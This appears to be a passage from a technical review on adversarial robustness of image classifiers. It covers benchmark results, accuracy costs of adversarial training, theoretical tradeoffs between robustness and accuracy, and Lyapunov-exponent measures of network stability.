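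| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% | 76.52 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | leaderboard's first | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.94 |

The robust accuracies are all upper estimates. CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, and the best networks on it have robust accuracy more than 30 points below their test accuracy. ImageNet's gap is smaller, but its perturbation budget is half as large, so the smaller gap doesn't mean ImageNet is easier.

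Much of the progress came from additional training data. The leading CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. When Wu and colleagues trained one of their transformers on only the original images, it had a test accuracy of 77.16% and an accuracy of 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. When generated images made up nine tenths of the training mix, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

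RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy alone, so a network with much higher test accuracy can rank below one that is only slightly more robust. MixedNUTS, third on CIFAR-100, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than a point below the leader's, but its test accuracy is 83.08%, almost eight points higher. The leaderboard also restricts entries to networks with deterministic predictions, usable gradients and no optimisation loop inside the prediction. That rules out the randomised oscillator network from the previous section, whose reported robust accuracy would otherwise have put it first.

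These figures cover only changes within the budget. In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and the three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur.

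### What robustness costs on unmodified images

Adversarial training usually lowers test accuracy, and the gap between a robust network's test accuracy and its robust accuracy does not include this loss. Papers on robust networks seldom report what test accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 robust networks from the leaderboard by subtracting an ordinary network's test accuracy from the robust network's.

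The result depends on which ordinary network the robust one is compared with. Bunzel took several references from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results: the best accuracy on each data set, the median, the median of the top ten, and the best accuracy up to the year the robust network appeared. Bunzel also used the ordinary accuracy of the same architecture, which comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and found one for 184 of the networks. In 94 cases, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used that of a related one.

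| Data and budget | Robust networks | Mean test accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Against the best | Against the median | Same or related architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
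| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary network overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the best ordinary network is CoCa, which reaches 91.0%. It is a large model trained on images and text from far beyond ImageNet, so a robust network of modest size would be less accurate whatever method was used to train it. Comparing each robust network with the best ordinary network available that year changes little, because the best ordinary networks appeared early and remained the most accurate.

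The architecture-matched figure for CIFAR-100 also looks too large. According to Bunzel, the most robust network there, a modified WideResNet-70-16 with a test accuracy of 75.13%, trails its stand-in by 20.21 points. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, exactly what *VanillaBench* lists for the same stand-in on CIFAR-10. It lists only 80.75% for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 comparison probably uses the CIFAR-10 number by mistake, so the average loss of about 14 points across the exact matches is more reliable.

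For the other data sets, the average loss among exact architecture matches is four to nine points. This may understate the loss, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts did not have. It may also overstate the loss for newer networks, since the averages include many old ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have a mean test accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. On ImageNet, the mean test accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, and the gap to the best ordinary network shrank from 25 points to under 14. A few robust networks beat their architecture-matched reference, by at most 0.40 points.

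*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) allows a cleaner comparison on ImageNet. With ordinary training, three sizes of the same transformer, XCiT, reach test accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. With adversarial training, they reach 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, about eight to nine points lower, but their robust accuracy under perturbations of size 4/255 rises to between 41.78% and 47.60%.

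### Would larger networks close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, tried to predict how far the same method could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on synthetic data sets of 5 million to 100 million images. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss,

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

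where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large they became. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

Even with perfectly realistic images, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. Their best network used just over $10^{21}$ operations, so the forecast extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion in computation, for one family of networks and one training method. The forecast is a good reason not to rely on scale alone, but it can't rule out a better method.

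They also tested whether people would do better. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those images and got about 64% right on average. If people also recognised the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%. This is close to the plateau in the fitted curve, but there were only three raters and the agreement may be a coincidence. The attack was also aimed at the network, so 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

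People misclassified some of the images because the attack had changed what the picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 images as invalid because too few of the four raters, one of which was GPT-4, could still recognise the labelled class. These images make up 7% of the test set; the "roughly 10%" in the paper's summary is the human error rate. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. A budget of 8/255 is therefore too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures, and a network could only get a perfect score at that budget by giving labels that people would reject.

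Invalid images explain only part of the shortfall. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, which still leaves the network about 17 points behind.

The record has risen little since then. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97%, which is 1.26 points above the 2024 result, but the 2024 network still led the leaderboard in April 2026. Research comparing networks with people has moved to larger photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and 17 more from RobustBench. As its title states, a network can resist attacks without categorizing images as people do.

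### A budget set by measurement error

The budget of 8/255 is a convention, but in experimental physics the precision of the instruments can set the budget. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) attacked three classifiers that sort simulated proton collisions, and allowed no measurement to move by more than three standard errors. For most of the measurements, they set the standard error to 2% for a particle's momentum across the beam, 0.1% for angles and 0.5% for the distance by which a track misses the collision point. The settings for the transformer were slightly different.

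They also wanted changes that a physicist would not notice. Their version of PGD raises the classifier's loss while penalizing changes to the histogram of any measurement and shifts that are large relative to the measurement error. The histograms and the correlations between measurements looked the same after the attack. A second network, trained to tell the altered collisions from the originals, did no better than guessing.

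The attack still changed 2–3% of the classifiers' decisions, mostly for collisions that were already close to the decision threshold. The table measures the damage using efficiency and AUC. Efficiency is the share of wanted collisions that a classifier keeps when it rejects a fixed share of the unwanted ones. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random wanted collision above a random unwanted one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

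| Task | Network | Network's efficiency | Network's AUC | Simple rule's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W-boson pairs | fully connected, about 7,000 weights | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.842 → 0.815 | 0.394 → 0.394 |
| Quark jets or gluon jets | graph network, about 100,000 weights | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.704 → 0.692 | 0.571 → 0.563 |
| Missing energy above or below 60 GeV | transformer, about 400,000 weights | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.668 → 0.658 | 0.405 → 0.401 |

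These losses of one to three points are much smaller than those on CIFAR-10, but they matter in a field that measures quantities to within a few per cent. The worst case within the measurement errors is larger, because the penalties restricted the attack. The losses do not show that real measurements are biased, since there is no reason to expect detector errors to combine in a way that misleads a classifier. Flek and colleagues propose using the loss of accuracy to estimate an uncertainty that the usual checks miss.

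The last column gives the results for simple rules, such as requiring more than two jets above certain momenta. Flek and colleagues conclude that such rules are much less sensitive than networks, but they designed the attack to fool the networks, not the rules. The rules are also far less accurate. At the same rejection rate, the top-quark network under attack still keeps 58% of the wanted events, while the rule keeps 39%. The smallest network lost the most. Flek and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a few dominant measurements, but each network had a different task, so its size and design may not be the reason.

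Retraining on a mixture of original and altered collisions removed the measured losses, with almost no drop in performance on the original data. The retrained top-quark network had an efficiency of 0.603 on the original test events and 0.614 on the altered ones. But those altered events came from an attack on the network before retraining, and a fair test would require a new attack on the retrained network.

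## Must a robust network be less accurate?

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the robust networks in Bunzel's comparison have test accuracy four to nine points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same architecture. An average over existing networks can't show whether a better training method would remove the loss. Mathematicians have constructed data distributions for which no method can remove it. Nobody has proved the same for photographs, and experiments suggest that at least part of the loss on photographs comes from current training methods.

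### A distribution that forces a choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs the best-known such distribution. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

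Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$. A classifier that outputs the sign of $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 of them cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$, so a classifier that outputs its sign has accuracy

$$\Phi(0.03/0.01) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%,$$

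where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This moves the mean of the average to $-0.03y$, and accuracy drops to $\Phi(-3) \approx 0.1\%$. The classifier that uses $x_1$ keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of $x_1$, which is 1 or −1.

No cleverer classifier gets the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is an error rate, not a perturbation), then at any budget of $2\eta$ or more

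$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 99.9% accuracy has at most 1.9%.

The 19 comes from inputs with $x_1 = +1$ whose weak features lean negative. In unmodified data, 5% of the negative examples look like this because their $x_1$ is wrong. Under attack, 95% of the positive examples look like this too. The classifier cannot tell these two groups apart. If it outputs −1, it gets the unmodified negative examples right and the attacked positive ones wrong, and the attacked ones are 19 times as common.

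The theorem covers classifiers of any size, even with unlimited training data, so the tradeoff comes entirely from the distribution. The robust feature must sometimes be wrong, because as $p$ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit and the bound becomes vacuous. The errors of $x_1$ must also be independent of the weak features given the label, so that the weak features can correct them. Finally, the perturbation budget must be large enough to make one class's weak features look exactly like the other's without changing the true label.

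In Tsipras and colleagues' own experiments on real images, adversarial training didn't always lower test accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, training at a budget of 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 29.45% to 95.05%, while test accuracy barely changed, from 99.31% to 99.36%. At a budget of 0.3, test accuracy fell to 97.37%. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 92.20% to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255 and to 79.57% at 8/255.

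*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result, again for a constructed distribution, in which some examples carry a weaker signal than others. If the training set includes more examples whose signal is below the budget, an adversarially trained classifier becomes more accurate on unmodified examples of that kind and less accurate on attacked ones.

### Real classes are further apart than the budget

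The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether image classes do too. For each data set, they searched for the two images with different labels that were closest in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Data set | Closest test and training image | Closest pair within the training set | Usual budget |
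|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the closest pair is more than twice the budget apart.

If any two images from different classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust. An attacker who moves an image by less than $\varepsilon$ leaves it within $\varepsilon$ of its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

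That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The proof requires the distance between entire classes, but the table gives distances between sampled images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Separation is also a weak condition, because it shows that a robust classifier exists but not that anyone can find it from data. Pictures of random static with randomly assigned labels would easily meet the condition, since two such pictures almost always differ a great deal in at least one pixel, yet nobody could learn to predict the labels.

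*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a version of this gap for a family of distributions. In each distribution, one fragile feature always has the same sign as the label, so a learner can easily reach 100% test accuracy. Other features, which small perturbations can't disturb, also determine the label, but through a function that differs between distributions. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for every distribution in the family, but every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family.

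For real images, the best evidence that learning is the obstacle is the gap between training and test results. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.51% of the test images, so much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images. On SVHN, dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random neurons during training, raised the test accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout was still about two and a half points more accurate on unmodified images, at 96.66%. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10.

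More data also helps. When Wu and colleagues added generated images to their training set, test accuracy and accuracy under attack each rose by about 17 points, so the two goals were not in direct conflict at that level of performance. But neither result shows that enough data would eliminate the remaining loss of accuracy.

### Smoothness takes more weights

A robust classifier may also need to be a more complicated function than one that is only accurate. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts Nakkiran's proposal that adversarial training lowers accuracy because the networks in use are too simple to be both robust and accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a precise statement of this kind, measuring robustness by the Lipschitz constant.

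Suppose a network with $N$ weights trains on $n$ examples, each with $d$ input values, and the labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the network fits the training labels better than the noise should allow, with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2 - \gamma$, then with high probability

$$\text{Lip}(f) \ge C\,\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}},$$

where $C$ is constant up to logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ labels takes roughly $n$ weights, but at that size the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping it constant takes about $nd$ weights.

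The proof starts from a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any such function is nearly constant on almost all of them: it strays from its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$ for some constant $c$. A nearly constant function rarely matches random labels, and its chance of matching all $n$ is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $N$ weights of limited size can represent about $e^N$ noticeably different functions, again up to logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about

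$$e^{N - nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/N}$.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in what they call a highly speculative exercise. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the predicted number of weights, $nd$, is between about 1 million and 9 million. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law is much closer to these results than the rule of one weight per example, but the jump came at less than a quarter of the smallest predicted size.

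*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the same bound under a weaker condition that allows data with heavier tails, but only for networks with at most about 61 weights per training example, or fewer once a logarithmic factor is included. For larger networks the general bound is weaker, and it requires only about $n\sqrt{d}$ weights for a smooth fit instead of about $nd$. Whether photographs meet either condition is an open question.

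The law does not rule out a network that is both robust and accurate on new images, because it concerns training error and does not apply to a network that stops learning before it fits the noise. A network can also have a large Lipschitz constant and still be robust near the images that matter. However, having enough weights does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 analysis in which one simple type of model, random features, stays non-robust at every size.

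### A theorem about untrained convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a result that sounds as if it settled the matter for the most common type of image classifier. "Most" refers to random draws of the weights. The theorem, published in February 2026, applies under these conditions:

- The network has a fixed number of convolutional layers and one final linear layer, and it classifies by the sign of a single output.
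- Every weight is an independent normal random number with mean zero. Its variance is one divided by the number of channels in the previous layer, or by the number of inputs in the case of the final layer.
- The number of channels does not grow too much from one layer to the next. It is at least of the order of the logarithm of the number of image positions, and at most the number of positions, which must itself be large enough.
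- The activation function is zero at zero and has two continuous, bounded derivatives, and its slopes at $r$ and $-r$ are never both close to zero. This excludes $\max(0,z)$ but allows smooth versions of it.
- The input is fixed in advance, and none of its values exceeds 1 in size.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a single gradient step of constant $\ell_2$ length changes the predicted class with probability at least 0.95. An image with $N_0$ values, most of them not close to zero, has a length of order $\sqrt{N_0}$, so the ratio of the step's length to the image's is of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this ratio is 1/55, or about 2%, times an unspecified constant that depends on the depth and the activation function.

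The proof shows that the output is typically of constant size, that its gradient has at least a constant length, and that the gradient hardly changes nearby. A step of constant length is therefore enough to change the output's sign. The argument relies throughout on the weights being random and independent, which they no longer are after training. A random network also isn't accurate to begin with, so the theorem can't show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It shows that a convolutional design doesn't make a network robust before training, and it leaves open what training can achieve.

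### Fragile features that predict the label

Tsipras and colleagues' weak features are an invention, but real images contain something similar. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any function $g$ of the input a feature. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] > 0$. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

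$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

To find out whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class at random, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "ship". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%.

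A small part of that score might come from faint visible traces of the target class. In a second version, the target depended on the true class, so all dogs might become ships and all ships trucks. A network that learned to recognise the visible animal or vehicle would get every test image wrong. The network trained on this version still scored 43.7%. The tiny perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images and predict their classes.

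*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks systematically drop useful nonrobust features, and suggests that one reason is that each feature an attacker can flip adds to the training loss. Losing these features would explain why test accuracy falls, since they carry real information about the label.

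*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Removing a bug does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

A fragile feature can also be useful without being necessary. Classifier B in the first section relied on one, and classifier A was just as accurate without it. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their experiments show that ordinary networks use fragile features of real images. It is still unknown whether the robust features of those images contain enough information for the same accuracy.

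### Networks that ignore real changes

A network can also be too insensitive. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study changes within a set size limit that alter the true class, as people judge it, but not the network's output. In one case, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly insensitive network still classifies it as a 3.

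The two errors trade off because the norm of a change is a poor measure of how much it alters what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of $\ell_2$ size 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easily recognisable. If a network keeps its answer under every change of size 19, it labels the pineapple a goldfinch. If engineers require robustness only to changes too small to include the pineapple, the network may again err on harmless changes of size 19. A distance that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would avoid this dilemma. But finding one is as hard as classification itself, because it could be used to classify a new picture by comparing it with labelled ones.

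Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 40 human judges. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4, an automated method succeeded on 37% of 100 images, and one of the researchers, editing by hand, succeeded on 88% of 50. They then ran a network that, for 87% of the test images, is certified to give the correct original label after any edit within that budget. On the 100 automated edits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the judges only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the edited image shows a different digit.

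More robust networks agreed with people less often. On the successful automated edits at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time and an adversarially trained one 16%. Agreement fell as the perturbations used in training grew larger. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits raised agreement, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

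Such a network can still score well on a test set, as Tramèr and colleagues explain with a small model. The true class is the sign of a feature $x_1$ that equals 0.5 or −0.5. Another feature, $x_2$, equals 1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in general, but it almost always matches the class in a cleaned-up data set. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ has nearly perfect robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, even though a change of just over 0.5 in $x_1$ reverses the true class. MNIST, whose digits are centred and straightened, seems to contain features like $x_2$.

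The human study also weakens the argument from class separation. The closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so a classifier exists that keeps the original label on every training image at a budget of 0.3. Yet at that budget, the automated edits changed the digit for human judges in 21% of cases. An image's true class can change at a much smaller distance than the distance between differently labelled images in the data set. On CIFAR-10, the closest such pair is almost seven times the usual budget apart, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within the budget changed some pictures so much that people no longer recognised the labelled class.

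## How is the dynamical stability of a trained network defined and measured?

Researchers measure dynamical stability by starting two runs of the same system from nearly the same state and tracking the gap between them. The state must change in steps, which in a trained network can be layers, elements of a sequence, or rounds of interaction with an environment.

### Layers, sequences and control loops

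An image classifier starts from the input $h_0 = x$, and each layer $F_k$ maps the state $h_k$ to $h_{k+1} = F_k(h_k)$. Each layer has its own weights and sometimes its own width, so the map changes at every step, and the sequence of states ends at the last layer.

A recurrent network takes one step per element of its input sequence:

$$h_t = \phi(a_t), \qquad a_t = V h_{t-1} + U x_t + b.$$

The weights $V$, $U$ and $b$ stay the same, but the network receives a new input element $x_t$ at each step. To test stability, researchers run the network twice on the same sequence and change only the starting state.

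For a control policy, the state belongs to the environment, for instance the joint angles and speeds of a robot. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action from the state $s_t$, and the environment responds with $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$. A small change in the state alters the next state both directly and through the policy's action $a$, so the Jacobian of one round is

$$J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

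Stability depends on both the policy and the environment. In the environment $s_{t+1} = 1.1\,s_t + a_t$, gaps between trajectories grow by 10% per step if the policy does nothing. The policy $a = -0.3s$ changes the factor from 1.1 to 0.8, so gaps shrink by 20% per step. The policy $a = -2.3s$ overcorrects and changes the factor to −1.2, so gaps switch sign and grow by 20% per step.

### The Lyapunov exponent

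Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between the two runs after $t$ steps. The Lyapunov exponent is its average exponential growth rate,

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{|\delta_0|\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|\delta_t|}{|\delta_0|}.$$

Growth of 10% per step gives $\ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$, and shrinkage of 10% per step gives $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.105$. The starting gap must be taken to zero before the number of steps is taken to infinity. Otherwise, if the states stay within a bounded region, the gap cannot outgrow that region, so the average would tend to zero even in a system that keeps pulling neighbouring states apart.

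Such a gap follows the Jacobians along the run:

$$\delta_t = J_t J_{t-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta_0 = T_t\,\delta_0 .$$

In the recurrent network above, $J_t$ is $V$ with each row multiplied by the slope of $\phi$ at the corresponding entry of $a_t$. A state made of $n$ numbers has $n$ exponents, which together form the Lyapunov spectrum. Almost every starting gap has some component in the fastest-growing direction, so the largest exponent usually determines how fast the gap grows or shrinks in the long run.

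*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt et al., 2020) relates the stability of a network driven by inputs to the sign of its largest Lyapunov exponent. If the exponent is negative, two runs on the same input sequence converge to the same path, even from different starting states. If it is positive, the runs separate, however close they began. The exponents depend on the statistics of the inputs but not on the particular sequence, provided those statistics don't change over time.

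In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) also use the sum of all the exponents, which is the growth rate of a small volume of states. They call a controlled system stable if its largest exponent is negative, chaotic if the largest is positive but the sum is negative, and unstable if both are positive. The chaotic label is appropriate only if the states stay bounded, which the signs alone do not guarantee. For example, a map that doubles one coordinate and divides the other by ten has a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, but it sends almost every starting state to infinity.

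### A network that stops after a few layers

The limit $t\to\infty$ is undefined for a classifier with 16 layers, and extending the network with infinitely many layers would make the limit depend only on the added layers. If those layers copied their input, the gap would stop changing after layer 16, and the average growth rate would tend to zero whatever the first 16 layers did. If they doubled their input, the rate would tend to $\ln 2$.

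The finite-time exponent stops at the last real step. If the starting gap points in the direction $u$, a vector of length one, then $k$ steps stretch it by the factor $|T_k u|$. The largest such factor over all directions is, by definition, the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $T_k$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of steps gives

$$\lambda^{(k)}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\ln \sigma_1\big(T_k(x)\big).$$

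The other singular values give the rest of the finite-time spectrum in the same way. For the two layers in the first section that together stretch every vector by 1.5, the finite-time exponent is $\tfrac12\ln 1.5 \approx 0.20$.

The finite-time exponent, unlike the limit, depends on the input. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, point out that the average over many inputs can be zero even when some of them have large positive exponents. If half of the images have an exponent of 0.2 in a 16-layer network and the other half have −0.2, the average is zero, but the network stretches small changes to images in the first half by a factor of $e^{3.2} \approx 25$.

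The finite-time exponent also depends on where the output is measured and in what units. Multiplying the scores of a 16-layer classifier by 100 adds $\ln(100)/16 \approx 0.29$ to every exponent but changes no prediction. For this reason, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, treat the last hidden layer, the scores and the probabilities as separate endpoints. They also warn that the predicted class does not necessarily change in regions where the network strongly stretches its inputs.

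### Computing the whole spectrum

The definition suggests multiplying all the Jacobians together and computing the singular values of the product. Over a long run this fails numerically, because some entries become enormous and the slower directions disappear in rounding error. The standard method, which Benettin and colleagues devised, measures the growth in small portions instead:

1. Run the system without recording anything until its state settles into its usual range.
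2. Choose $n$ perpendicular vectors of length one and make them the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. At each step, compute the Jacobian $J$ at the current state and multiply it by $Q$.
4. Factor the product as $JQ = Q'R$. The columns of $Q'$ are again perpendicular and of length one, and $R$ has zeros below its diagonal and positive numbers on it.
5. Add $\ln R_{ii}$ to the running total for exponent $i$, and continue with $Q'$ in place of $Q$.
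6. After $T$ steps, divide each total by $T$.

The diagonal entries of $R$ give the growth of lengths, areas and volumes. $R_{11}$ is the factor by which the first vector lengthens. $R_{22}$ is the length of the part of the second stretched vector that is perpendicular to the first, so $R_{11}R_{22}$ is the area of the parallelogram they span. That area grows at the rate $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, and subtracting $\lambda_1$ leaves $\lambda_2$. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008), a review, extends the argument to any number of vectors.

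Without step 4, all the vectors would turn towards the direction of fastest growth. For example, a map that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second brings the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to within two trillionths of a radian of each other in 20 steps. Re-orthonormalising keeps them apart and recovers both exponents, 0.69 and −0.69.

Vogt and colleagues ran the method for 100 steps on each of ten test sequences and averaged the results, which took about 4% as long as training the network. The factorisation takes the most computation, so Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, perform it only once every several steps. They also discard the start of each run, as does *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), which adapts the algorithm of Vogt and colleagues. Young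 and Pugeault worked without the Jacobian by running copies of the simulated environment for 1,000 steps from states displaced by $10^{-4}$, with one copy per state dimension. They re-orthonormalised the displacements every ten steps and averaged over 20 starting states.

The estimates converge slowly. According to the 2008 review, after an initial period the estimate at time $t$ differs from the true exponent by roughly a constant divided by $t$, plus noise. One chaotic system in the review has a largest exponent of about $1.6\times10^{-7}$. If the constant is around 1, distinguishing this exponent from zero takes several million steps. A run of 100 or 1,000 steps can show the sign of a clearly positive or negative exponent, but not of one very close to zero.

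### Growth before decay

The simplest system applies the same matrix $A$ at every step, so that $x_{k+1} = Ax_k$ and $T_k = A^k$. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is $\ln\rho(A)$, where the spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $A$. If $\rho(A) < 1$, every gap shrinks toward zero in the long run. The spectral norm $\|A\|$, which is the most that one step can stretch a gap, is never smaller than the spectral radius and can be much larger.

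Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^k & 10k\cdot 0.9^{k-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^k \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the spectral radius is 0.9, but the spectral norm is 10.08. At each step, the second coordinate adds ten times its value to the first. Starting from (0, 1), the first coordinate rises to 10, 18 and 24.3 in the first three steps and peaks at 38.7 at steps 9 and 10. It then decays, but is still slightly above 1 at step 62 and falls to 0.03 by step 100.

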